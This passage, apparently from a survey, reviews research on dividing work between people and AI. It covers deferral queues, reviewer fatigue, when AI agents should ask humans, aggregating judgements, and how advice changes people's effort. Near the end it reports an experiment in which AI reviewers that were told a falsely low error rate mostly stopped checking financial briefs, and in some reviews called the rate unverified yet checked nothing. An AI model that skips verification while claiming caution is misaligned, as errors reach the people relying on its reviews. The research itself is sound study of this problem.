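*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models deferral to a queue of this kind. The AI decides at once whether to keep or remove each post and whether to also send it for review, based only on the post's type, such as its topic and wording. A reviewer can see how harmful the particular post is but may take a while to get to it, and a harmful post does damage for as long as it stays up.

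Platforms often send a post for review when its predicted harm is close to the borderline. Lykouris and Weng show why this can waste reviewers' time. Suppose type A posts are equally likely to do 0.1 units of harm or 0.1 units of good per hour, which puts them exactly on the borderline. Type B posts have a 20% chance of doing 3 units of harm and otherwise do 2 units of good, so on average they do one unit of good.

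Without review, the platform loses an average of 0.05 units per hour on a type A post, whether it keeps or removes the post. On a type B post, its best choice is to keep the post, which loses an average of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units per hour. Review is worth 12 times as much for type B, although type A looks more uncertain.

The algorithm sends a post for review if the loss that review could avoid over the post's lifetime, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting, which serves as an estimate of the loss from delay. If posts last ten hours and the weight is 1, a type B post joins the queue when fewer than six other type B posts are waiting, and a type A post joins only when no other type A posts are waiting. When a reviewer is free, she gets a post from the type with the longest queue, after adjusting for how long each type takes to review.

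The threshold for sending a post to a reviewer therefore rises and falls with the length of the queue. Lykouris and Weng compared the algorithm's average loss with that of a benchmark with the same reviewing capacity. In the worst case, the gap for a platform that uses only AI or only people grows at least in proportion to how long posts last. With their algorithm, it grows with the square root of that time, and they proved that no deterministic method can make it grow more slowly.

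The AI learns only from posts that people review. If it stops sending posts of one type for review, its mistakes on them may never be found. A version of the algorithm therefore reserves one priority place in the queue for a post whose label would be especially useful for later decisions. In all versions, a reviewer who eventually reaches a post judges it perfectly, however long she has been working.

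### The price of a minute's review

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) studies how long to spend on each case as well as which cases to review. In its model, an AI drafts a piece of work, such as a legal document or computer code, and a person may check it. Errors she misses come back later as extra work or do other damage.

Let π be the chance that a draft contains an error, K the loss if the error escapes, and θ the price of an hour of her time. Checking for r hours multiplies the chance that an error survives by e^(−κr), where κ measures how good she is at finding errors. The expected loss from one draft is then:

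πK · e^(−κr) + θr

The first moments of checking reduce the expected escape loss at a rate of κπK per hour. If this is below θ, she should not check at all, which gives a threshold of:

π* = θ / (κK)

Above the threshold, she should continue until another minute would reduce expected loss by less than that minute is worth. The same rule applies to extra readings.

The weight θ on each minute of checking reflects the delay it causes for the drafts waiting in the queue. In the model, halving the team's spare capacity makes θ four times as high if the arrival rate and the other quantities stay the same. θ is close to zero when the queue is almost empty and very high when the team can barely keep up.

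Bartolucci and Vivo give an example with κ = 2 and K = 2. When risky drafts become more common, reviewers spend more time checking, the queue grows, and θ rises from 0.43 to 1.32. The threshold for checking rises from about 11% to 33%, so a draft with a 20% chance of error no longer gets checked. For a draft with a 50% chance of error, the best checking time falls from 46 minutes to 13.

In the model, reviewers check each draft less when more of the drafts are wrong. This is the best use of a team that has too little time, although it could look like complacency. Adding reviewers or reducing the number of drafts would help, but telling the existing reviewers to be more careful would only lengthen the queue.

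The model also shows how average times can mislead a manager. In another example, a task takes an hour on average by hand and 51 minutes with AI. The AI figure includes a 30-minute check for every task and a long correction later for 15% of them. These corrections hold up everyone behind them. With one new task every two hours, the model's formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes with AI. With nine tasks every ten hours, the wait is almost five hours for manual work and just over three with AI. AI shortens the wait only above about 0.76 tasks an hour, when the manual team is so close to its limit that any reduction in average time helps a great deal.

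All these figures are illustrative, and Bartolucci and Vivo did not fit the model to workplace data. The prediction about thresholds would be fairly easy to test if an organisation recorded each draft's estimated risk, the time spent checking it and the length of the queue.

### Readings that tire the reader

Reading one case delays the others in the queue, and it can also make later readings worse by tiring the reader. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, more than three times the usual 50.

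Unlike standard deferral methods, FALCON counts how many cases the person has handled in the session. It assumes that her accuracy rises briefly as she warms up, then falls, slowly at first and then faster, until it levels off. For each new case, the system uses both the image and the count to decide whether to defer.

Suppose each scan the radiologist reads raises her chance of error on every later scan by 0.12 percentage points. If she has 50 more scans to read today, an extra reading now adds about 50 × 0.0012 = 0.06 expected errors. The algorithm should therefore handle a scan at this point even if her error rate on it is 0.03 lower, but she should read the same scan if it is the last of the day. A system should assign her only the scans on which her advantage over the algorithm exceeds the harm to later readings.

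FALCON also has to keep the person's total workload within set limits. During training, a multiplier sets a penalty for deferral. If the system defers too many cases, the penalty rises, and if it defers too few, a second multiplier starts to reward deferral. To have the AI decide about 40% of cases, Zhang and colleagues limited the person's share to between 55% and 65%.

They compared FALCON with four other deferral methods on a standard set of everyday images. The scores below average the accuracy over every possible division of work between the person and the AI, after each method had trained on the fatigue pattern in question:

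| Simulated person | FALCON | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Tires normally | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Tires quickly | 72.4 | 67.4 |

FALCON's advantage is small when the person hardly tires. On three other image datasets, including slides of colon tissue, it led the next best method by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

All the people in these tests were simulated. One test used a published curve in which radiologists' detection rate on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. FALCON again did best, but the test applied the curve to simulated answers about colon slides, so it shows only that the assumed decline is realistic in size.

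The simulated person's accuracy also depends only on how much work she has done. She is equally accurate on every kind of image, which removes one of the main reasons for deferral. Every case tires her equally, and she doesn't recover until the next session. A real radiologist can take a break, and in a system that includes breaks, a short rest might help more than a better choice of scans.

### When AI agents ask for help

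People increasingly supervise several AI agents at once, each working on a different task. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the example of two coding agents that stop at the same moment to ask the same person a question. One asks which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and the other asks whether customers can combine two discounts.

Most of the rules proposed for such agents don't account for the demands on that person's attention. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent escalate when its confidence is below a threshold, when it is about to do something irreversible, or when the action would exceed a spending limit. An agent following this rule would be just as likely to question a person who already has 30 other questions waiting as one who is idle.

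Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, limit the error rate instead. Their method uses experts' evaluations of trial answers to find a rule for releasing answers without review, and sends the rest to an expert. On questions about financial reports, the share of answers released rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as the experts evaluated more trial answers. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, well within the 5% limit. The method accounts for the experts' work before deployment, but not for whether a particular later case is worth an expert's time.

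*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models involve a person at sensible moments. A model and a person each controlled a figure in a maze, and on every turn the model chose which figure would move. Three of the four models could reliably solve the mazes alone. These models gave the person the first move about 80% of the time when the person's figure was closer to the target, and otherwise almost always chose their own figure. The fourth model, which solved only 22% of the mazes alone, showed no such pattern. A turn counted the same whoever took it, so the test did not reward a model for sparing the person effort. The four human players were also authors of the paper, so the results may not apply to other people.

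Wang and colleagues' model does penalize the use of human attention. Each question carries one penalty for interrupting the person and another for the time she takes to answer. Every unfinished task also adds a loss per period, which is larger for urgent tasks. An agent can ask, search its records for the answer, or get on with parts of the task that don't depend on it. It can also withdraw a question if it finds the answer first.

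They add to these fees a "pairwise price of shared attention", the extra loss when two tasks share one person instead of having one each. If neither agent can find its answer alone or has any other work to do, this price is the smaller of the two tasks' losses per period, multiplied by the average wait for the person. Suppose she is available half the time, so the average wait is two periods, and the tasks lose 4 and 1 per period. She should first answer the question from the task losing 4, and the price is 1 × 2 = 2.

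The calculation is usually harder, because the best question to answer first can depend on the other questions. In one of their examples, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives whose answer only she knows, she should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving her free for the third task. No system that scores each task separately can give the right order in both situations.

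An agent with other work to do may also need to ask a person sooner. An idle agent should check the records first, since it would otherwise be waiting. A busy agent can ask at once and keep working until the answer comes. In one example, adding one period of other work raises from 50% to 75% the chance that the person has to answer. A company that judged its agents by how seldom they asked questions would discourage them from asking early.

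Wang and colleagues' policy estimates the future loss from each task alone and from each pair of tasks. On 864 made-up sets of three or four tasks, its total loss was on average within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for deciding when to ask. It also had the lowest average loss when language-model agents carried out purchasing tasks. The model assumes that the person's answers are always right and that the agents know how likely a search is to succeed. It counts the time she needs to return to what she was doing only as part of a fixed penalty for each interruption.

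### Spending effort only on disagreements

A hospital can also reserve extra effort for cases where a person and the AI disagree. In independent aggregation, which Berger and colleagues call the "hybrid confirmation tree", a second, unaided person settles these cases.

Suppose people are right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right on 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of cases and both wrong on 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%. They disagree on the remaining 29%. A second person decides these cases and gets 80% of them right. Overall accuracy is 68% + 0.80 × 29% = 91.2%, with an average of 1.29 human readings per case.

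A majority vote among three people, with the third voting only if the first two disagree, would be right on 89.6% of cases and need an average of 2.32 human readings per case. Independent aggregation is right more often with little more than half as many human readings, because the AI replaces one of the people and is slightly more accurate than a person.

Compared with the AI alone, this policy removes 0.062 errors per case, or about 0.048 per reading. If the department requires each reading to remove more errors than that, it should use the AI alone. But if a radiologist has to read every scan anyway, for legal reasons, say, only the 0.29 extra readings per case count. Each of those removes about 0.21 errors compared with following the AI in every disagreement.

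These figures depend heavily on independence. Errors can be related in two ways, and both reduce the benefit. If the first person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, they agree on wrong answers and nobody checks them. If the second person tends to make the same mistakes as the first, she is less reliable in precisely the cases she has to settle. Here is what happens if the first two are both wrong on 10% of cases instead of 3%, or if the second person gets only 60% of the disagreements right:

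| Related errors | First person and AI both right | They disagree | Second person right in disagreements | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 29% | 80% | 91.2% |
| First person and AI | 75% | 15% | 80% | 87.0% |
| First and second person | 68% | 29% | 60% | 85.4% |
| Both | 75% | 15% | 60% | 84.0% |

In the last row, the hospital would do better to leave every case to the AI, which is right 85% of the time.

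Something like this happened in the six datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, which covered skin cancer, fake videos, forecasts of world events and predictions of rearrest. Independent aggregation beat a three-person majority vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It also did worse than the AI alone in all six. In five of them, people's answers were more closely related to one another than to the AI's.

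In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared independent aggregation with ordinary advice in ten datasets. Aggregation was more accurate in every one, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received advice changed their minds. But the second person was worse at catching the AI's mistakes, rejecting its wrong answers in 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who received advice.

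In every 100 cases, the AI was right in about 21 disagreements and wrong in about 13. On these averages, the second person would settle about 0.71 × 21 + 0.47 × 13 = 21 of these 34 correctly, the same number as someone who always followed the AI. The second reading therefore added little or no accuracy on average beyond the AI's own, though it ensured that a person had approved every decision. Both papers recombined judgements that people had already made, so neither shows how a second person would behave if she knew that she saw only disputed cases.

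Accuracy depends heavily on who the second person is. Among people of average ability, having a strong performer settle disagreements raised accuracy by 9.7 points compared with giving them AI advice, while having a weak performer do it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. A hospital could have junior doctors do the first readings and reserve its senior doctors for disagreements.

*PLACO* (Mallela, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of whom to consult when people charge different amounts. The system uses the AI's prediction and each person's record of past mistakes to estimate what each person would say about a case. It then consults only the people whose real answers seem likely to improve the result enough to justify paying them. On two sets of human-labelled images, it was about as accurate as earlier methods or more accurate, and it spent much less.

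Independent aggregation has a disadvantage compared with triage because someone has to read every case. On the first scan in the earlier example, the algorithm's error rate is 0.01 and people's is 0.10. Independent aggregation would use 1.11 readings and raise the error slightly, to 0.012.

The two methods can be combined. Suppose the algorithm decides the first two scans alone and the hospital uses independent aggregation on the other two. If errors are independent, the expected number of errors across all four scans is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.037 + 0.064 = 0.131. This is lower than the 0.15 from giving the difficult scans two readings each, and the combination takes an average of 2.56 readings instead of four. If errors are related, the advantage could easily disappear.

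### One or the other, but seldom both

Triage and independent aggregation both withhold the AI's prediction from the person judging the case. An experiment with radiologists gives a reason for doing so. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that 227 radiologists read chest X-rays in the experiment.

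The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not consistently help. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. The same faint shadow can mislead both the radiologist and the software, so their agreement should reassure her less than it does.

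Agarwal and colleagues then worked out how a hospital should assign cases when its radiologists make these mistakes. They concluded that, unless the mistakes can be corrected, the hospital should give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. This agrees with Raghu and colleagues' triage and goes against the common practice of showing radiologists the AI's prediction for every scan.

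Agarwal and colleagues' proposal needs less human effort than independent aggregation. Under their proposal, a radiologist reads some of the scans once and nobody reads the rest, while independent aggregation needs at least one reading of every scan. A department with too few radiologists may have to choose the proposal. A department that can do more readings, or that must by law have a person approve every diagnosis, has more reason to consider independent aggregation.

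The conclusion also depends on how these radiologists used the predictions. The clinical history helped them, so they could use some kinds of additional information well. If training or a different display led them to weigh the AI's predictions correctly, assistance would become worthwhile on more cases, and the best division of work would change.

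## Does seeing a prediction reduce a person's own effort?

The models of advice described so far take the radiologist's judgement h as given, so the system can affect whether she keeps it but not how carefully she forms it. But if she has already seen a prediction, or knows that one is coming, she has less reason to study the scan. Her judgement may then be worse than the judgements in the records the system learned from.

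Suppose half of the scans sent to a doctor show pneumonia. If she looks carefully, she is right 90% of the time, but she considers the effort as bad as 0.1 of a wrong decision. Without software, she can only look or guess, and a guess is right half the time. Looking therefore raises her accuracy by 0.4, which is well worth the effort. Then the hospital shows her a prediction that is right 85% of the time. Looking would now raise her accuracy by only 0.05, which does not justify an effort of 0.1, so she accepts the prediction without looking. Although she has weighed the effort against the benefit correctly, the share of correct decisions falls from 90% to 85%.

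### Buying as much information as she wants

The radiologist in this example can take one careful look or none. In rational inattention, a theory that began with the economist Christopher Sims, a person can acquire any amount of information, and keeps looking until a little more certainty is no longer worth the mental effort.

The theory usually measures uncertainty by entropy. If she gives one of two answers a probability b, the entropy of her belief is:

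entropy(b) = −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b)

The entropy of a person's belief about two possible answers is 0.69 when she is evenly torn, 0.33 when she is 90% sure of one, and zero when she is certain. The effort of looking is the average fall in entropy multiplied by λ, the effort needed per unit of entropy reduced, which would be higher for someone tired or hurried.

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, solve this problem for a yes-or-no question on which both errors count equally. The person stops once her confidence in either answer reaches:

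e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

With λ = 0.455, this is 90%. If she is less sure than that, she looks until she reaches 90%, wherever she started. If she is already at least 90% sure, she does not look at all. A prediction changes only her starting point:

| Prediction she sees first | Her confidence in it before looking | Effort of looking | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.168 | 90% |
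| Right 60% of the time | 60% | 0.158 | 90% |
| Right 80% of the time | 80% | 0.080 | 90% |
| Right 90% of the time | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| Right 95% of the time | 95% | 0 | 95% |

Unless the prediction is more than 90% accurate, its only benefit is saving effort. A hospital that compared only final accuracy would find no effect from software that is right 80% of the time, even though the software more than halved the user's effort.

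### Predictions can also make people work harder

*Human and Machine* concludes that predictions never lower overall accuracy in this framework. In the main version, the software gives correct but incomplete information. It either rules out a disease for certain or leaves it possible. The conclusion also holds if the software makes errors or the person distrusts it.

Seeing a prediction can increase or reduce a person's effort. Suppose that only 80 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia and λ is still 0.455. The radiologist starts out 92% sure that each patient is healthy, so in the model she reports every scan as clear without studying it and misses all 80 cases. Now suppose software correctly clears 840 patients and leaves 160, half of whom are ill. She starts each of these 160 scans thinking the patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy, and studies it until she is 90% sure. She misses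 eight cases and raises eight false alarms.

The software increased her effort from zero to 0.168 on each of the 160 scans. It also led her to make false alarms, when she had made none before, but her total errors fell from 80 to 16. Boyacı and colleagues found that software can increase effort when the person strongly favours one answer beforehand, because it turns some easy cases into hard ones.

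### Three kinds of patient

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) show in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that advice can worsen the decisions of a person who manages her effort in this way. In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients of three kinds. Treatment is worth 3 to a severe patient, 1 to a mild one and −3 to any other. The doctor can investigate before she decides, and her effort again depends on entropy, with λ = 1. The software identifies severe patients perfectly but cannot tell the other two kinds apart.

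These are the results for 1,000 patients, with the numbers treated worked out from the example's payoffs:

| Patients | Number | Value of treating one | Treated without software | Treated with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 3 | 86 | 100 |
| Mild | 300 | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| Harmed by treatment | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| **Total value of the decisions** | | | **364** | **300** |

Without the software, the doctor investigates mainly because a patient might be severe, and she also finds many of the mild patients who would benefit from treatment. Once the software has picked out the severe patients, the remaining benefit is too small to justify investigating the others. She therefore treats none of them, and the value of her decisions falls by about 18%.

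Making the software more informative could lower the total value before raising it. If the software identified severe patients on only half of the days, chosen at random, the total value would average 332, between the results with and without the software. If it identified all three kinds of patient perfectly, the value would rise to 600. Chen and colleagues proved that whenever some advice does harm, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. They also showed that making advice easier to interpret can worsen decisions, because a person who understands it more easily may investigate less.

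### What separates the two results

The disagreement comes from the assumed number of possible outcomes. Chen and colleagues proved that with two outcomes, advice never lowers the quality of decisions under any effort cost in their class, whatever actions are available and however much each error matters. The costs in this class depend on the expected fall in some measure of uncertainty. Entropy is one such measure, and the treatment example uses it, so their broader class of costs does not explain the disagreement.

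When there are three possible outcomes rather than two, an investigation can answer several questions instead of just one, and advice that answers the most valuable question can remove the reason to investigate the others.

With more than two outcomes, advice can do harm but does not always do so. Boyacı and colleagues extended their model to three outcomes, each with its own equally valuable correct answer, and still found no loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues proved that advice does no harm under these conditions with any number of outcomes, if effort depends on entropy. Advice can do harm when there are four outcomes of unequal importance. In their example of a triage system with three urgent categories and a routine one, advice draws attention away from distinguishing the urgent cases, though the loss is only 0.6%.

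A radiologist rarely looks for only one thing. A tool that settled whether a patient had pneumonia could remove her main reason for studying the scan, and she might then miss a small tumour that the tool was not built to find. Neither model was fitted to radiology data, so we cannot use them to estimate how often this happens.

Both results also assume that the person can acquire any amount of any kind of information. The opening example allowed only one careful look, so this assumption failed, and advice did harm even though the question was yes-or-no. Boyacı and colleagues give a similar example with tests of fixed accuracy, in which correct information from a machine lowers the person's accuracy from 70% to about 67%. At their exact numbers, she is indifferent between testing and stopping. Slightly stronger advice makes stopping strictly better and still leaves her less accurate than she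 was alone.

A doctor often has to order a whole scan or none at all. If her choices are of this kind, the guarantee for yes-or-no questions no longer applies. The objection to models with fixed tests, that it is "not credible" that free and accurate information could make someone less accurate, therefore seems too strong.

### Who benefits from the saved effort

The doctor in the treatment example is better off with the software. Without it, her decisions are worth 0.364 per patient and her investigations take effort worth 0.244, for a net value of 0.120. With it, she makes no effort and her decisions are worth 0.300, which is also the net value. Advice never lowers the net value when effort depends on entropy, but Chen and colleagues give an example with another measure of uncertainty in which advice lowers both the value of the decisions and the net value.

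Whether the hospital should object depends on how she uses the time she saves. If she spends it on other patients, their better care may outweigh the harm from her worse decisions. If she goes home earlier on the same salary, she benefits while her patients are worse off. The total team loss used for selective advice would count only the worse decisions, because it leaves out the effort of reaching a judgement.

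### Judging first does not remove the incentive

Under the form of advice described at the start, the radiologist records h before she sees the prediction, but she can still look less carefully if she expects one. Suppose that a careful reading takes 0.06 more effort than a quick one and raises her accuracy from 80% to 90%. On her own, she should read carefully. But if she will then see a prediction that is right 92% of the time and adopt it whenever it contradicts her, the final decision will always match the prediction, so reading carefully won't improve it.

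The accuracy of the final decisions rises from 90% to 92%, but h is now right only 80% of the time. If her errors are unrelated to the software's, contradictions rise from about 16 to 25 in every 100 scans. A system that learned from her earlier, careful readings would underestimate both her error rate and the number of contradictions.

In Noti and Chen's experiment, initial estimates shifted when participants received advice every time. This is indirect evidence that expecting advice changes people's initial judgements, but the shift may reflect what participants had learned about how the algorithm tends to predict, rather than less effort.

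### Mazes, consultants and physicians

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI against its benefits. In a set of experiments, 731 people looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. The experiments measured over-reliance, or how often people agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

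On easy mazes, people over-relied on the AI equally often whether or not it explained its answer. On harder mazes, an explanation reduced over-reliance, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to check reduced it further, and so did a larger payment for a correct answer. In the last of five studies, people also put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

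Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that this was because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In a reading test, for instance, a person might have to read a long explanation instead of the passage.

The effect of payment fits rational inattention particularly well, since paying people more did not make the AI more accurate. But over-reliance is an indirect measure of effort, because someone can study a maze and still get it wrong. A person can also be certain that a route out of a maze is correct, which a radiologist often cannot be about a diagnosis.

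Two later experiments with professionals point in different directions. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalyses one by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants worked on a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly:

| Help available | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% |

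The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have judged its reliability correctly and cared little about an error in an experiment. Lijo notes that the results cannot distinguish these explanations. GPT-4 also did part of the work, so the time saved does not measure reduced checking alone.

Lijo also reports a 2025 experiment by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with AI assistance took 119 seconds longer per case and scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning. The extra time is consistent with Boyacı and colleagues' finding that advice can increase effort, although the physicians may have needed it just to use the AI.

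### How much to check as drafts improve

Lijo also models a worker who checks an AI's draft for a single defect, much as in the earlier model of reviewing drafts from a queue, but with no other drafts waiting. In his example, a defect takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and one that gets through does 600 minutes of damage. Checking is worthwhile only if the draft's error rate is above:

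5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85%

Above that rate, the best checking time is 5 × ln(error rate / 0.85%) minutes:

| Draft's error rate | Best checking time | Drafts that go out with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 0.85% |
| 30% | 18 minutes | 0.85% |

As in the table for pneumonia, a better AI at first saves effort without improving the final result. When the AI's error rate falls from 30% to 1%, the worker spends 17 fewer minutes checking each draft, but the same share of finished drafts is wrong.

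This depends on her knowing the AI's error rate. If she believes the rate is a tenth of its true value, and still checks a little, she saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many defects. Including the damage from those defects, she loses 33.5 minutes. If she instead believes the rate is ten times its true value, she loses only about seven minutes.

Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers, all copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results do not show how a human radiologist or analyst would behave. Each reviewer received a financial brief with nine figures and could look up the source of each one. Under its instructions, a lookup counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as 600 minutes, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if the brief had more than a 4.5% chance of containing an error.

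When the reviewers were told the true error rate, they made more lookups on average as it rose, but in 96% of reviews they checked either every figure or none. At an error rate of 2%, they checked nothing in three out of four reviews, and at 10% or higher they checked every figure in every review. The model had predicted that lookups would increase gradually.

In another test, 30% of the briefs contained an error. Reviewers who were told the true rate let no errors through. When Lijo told them the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 made no lookups, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Whenever a reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the brief, so the extra errors came entirely from checking less. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

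A reviewer that checks either everything or nothing has the same problem as one that takes a single careful look. If a drafter's error rate fell from 10% to 3%, a reviewer that followed its instructions would stop checking, and errors in the finished briefs would rise from zero to 3%. Lijo's test had too few defective briefs at low error rates to confirm this.

### Agreement is not free

The break-even rule for advice applies a penalty of α when a prediction contradicts the radiologist and no penalty when it agrees with her. This makes sense if she has finished studying the scan before the prediction appears. If she has only glanced at the scan, a prediction that agrees with her can lead her to stop studying it.

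Suppose that after a glance she is 80% sure of her answer, and would normally keep looking until she was 90% sure. The software is right 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to hers. With λ = 0.455 as before, this is what happens next:

| What the software shows | How often | Her confidence afterwards | Further effort | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 80% | 0.080 | 90% |
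| A prediction that agrees | 68% | 94% | 0 | 94% |
| A prediction that contradicts her | 32% | 50% | 0.168 | 90% |

A contradiction adds 0.088 to her effort compared with seeing no prediction, which is the reconciliation cost α in this example. Showing every prediction still reduces her effort by 0.026 per scan, because she stops early whenever the software agrees. An adviser that counted only the added effort from contradictions would estimate an increase of 0.028 per scan, and could withhold predictions that would have saved her work.

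The example also suggests that comparing contradictions with agreements can overstate α. The difference between them is 0.168, almost twice the true α, because agreement makes scans quicker to read. For the same reason, the extra 62 seconds that radiologists spent on unconfirmed flags in the study of brain scans may overstate the effort of a contradiction.

Agreement can also do harm. Suppose the software makes exactly the same mistakes as the radiologist does at first glance, so it always agrees with her and gives her no new information. If she treats it as independent evidence, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did, she will think she is 94% likely to be right and stop looking, but she will be right only 80% of the time. On her own, she would have kept looking and been right 90% of the time. The break-even rule would miss this loss because the software never contradicts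 her.

A hospital could detect this loss by randomising which scans come with a prediction. It would have to compare effort as well as accuracy, and include the scans on which the radiologist and the software agreed. Chen and colleagues recommend recording follow-up tests, reviews of patient records and other checks alongside final decisions. Reading times alone would not be enough, because a radiologist who finishes sooner may have learned what she needed from the prediction or may have stopped looking too early.

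## How do people respond when an adviser sometimes stays silent?

The break-even rule compares advising a radiologist with staying silent, and it assumes that without advice she keeps her initial judgement h. But a radiologist who knows that the software sometimes withholds its prediction may draw conclusions from not getting one. Seeing fewer predictions may also change how she treats the next one.

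### An adviser that skips two questions

In October 2026, Wolczynski and colleagues reported a preregistered experiment on this question. Participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as how to invest retirement savings or which credit card to get. For each, they chose from four or five options and rated their confidence. They then saw a message from an AI adviser and could change their choice. They never learned whether their answers were right.

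Every question had two good options, and the rest were clearly worse. The adviser could contradict someone who had chosen one good option by recommending the other, and still be correct. All the advice in both groups was correct, so accuracy could not explain any difference in acceptance between them.

| Questions | Selective adviser | Constant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Confirms a good choice and corrects a bad one | The same |
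| 3–6 | The same, except that two random questions get the message "No advice available" | The same, except that on two random questions it always recommends a different option |
| 7–8 | Always recommends a good option that the participant did not choose | The same |

Participants with the selective adviser had read that it made recommendations only when they would be highly valuable, while the others had read that theirs advised on every decision. The researchers measured acceptance on the last two questions, where every recommendation contradicted the participant's choice, so the share of recommendations that participants adopted directly measures the acceptance probability p.

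The researchers recruited 600 people online and excluded those who failed checks for bots, attention or understanding of the instructions. That left 455, of whom 242 had the selective adviser. The 115 who agreed most strongly with statements such as "I am able to recognize a good financial investment" counted as experts, so expertise here was self-rated. Participants' accuracy on the early questions did not predict how they responded to the selective adviser.

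### Who accepted more advice

| Participants | Accepted advice from the constant adviser | Accepted advice from the selective adviser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |

The results support the claim that the two kinds of participant responded differently. The two differences are 20 points apart (p = 0.027, or 0.016 after adjusting for factors such as initial confidence). But the fall among the non-experts could easily be due to chance.

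Wolczynski and colleagues do not report a separate test of the rise among self-rated experts. Their standard errors imply an unadjusted p-value of about 0.07. The adjusted model would probably give a lower p-value, but it adjusts for the time people took after seeing the advice, which the adviser's earlier silence could have affected.

The result also depends on who counts as an expert. When the researchers lowered the cut-off for self-rated expertise, the gap shrank and could have been due to chance. When they raised it, the gap grew, although the highest cut-off left only 30 experts. They conclude that the effect appears only among people who rate their own expertise highly.

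Across all participants, acceptance was about 64% with either adviser. Noti and Chen had found much higher acceptance when advice was scarcer, but this study found no such general effect, perhaps because the selective adviser was silent only twice. If a company tested a selective adviser on a mixed group of users and looked only at the average, it could wrongly conclude that silence affected no one.

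### Did silence save effort?

After the last question, participants rated three statements about the burden of using the AI, such as how hard it was to judge when to rely on it. On a scale from 1 to 5, self-rated experts reported an average burden of 2.64 with the constant adviser and 2.14 with the selective one. Everyone else averaged 2.81 with both.

This is hard to explain with a single reconciliation cost α for everyone. Over the first six questions, the constant adviser contradicted people about three times on average, and the selective adviser once. If every contradiction took the same effort, non-experts should have felt some relief too. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that when the adviser was silent, non-experts had to deal with an unfamiliar question alone and work out why it had said nothing.

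The recorded times differ from the ratings. On questions 3 to 6, people with the selective adviser spent about 20 seconds less per question after its message appeared, and the difference was almost the same for self-rated experts and everyone else. Much of it was presumably reading time, since a typical recommendation was 150–250 words long. The burden ratings therefore reflect something other than time, but they do not measure α, because they cover the whole experience of using the AI.

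The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They estimated that lower burden raised acceptance among self-rated experts by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.2). That is less than a sixth of the 15-point rise, so the paper's claim that burden accounts for the two groups' different responses is too strong.

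The analysis estimated that silence had almost no remaining effect after accounting for burden. But it assumed this remaining effect was the same for experts and non-experts. If silence helped one group and put off the other for reasons unrelated to burden, the two effects could cancel out.

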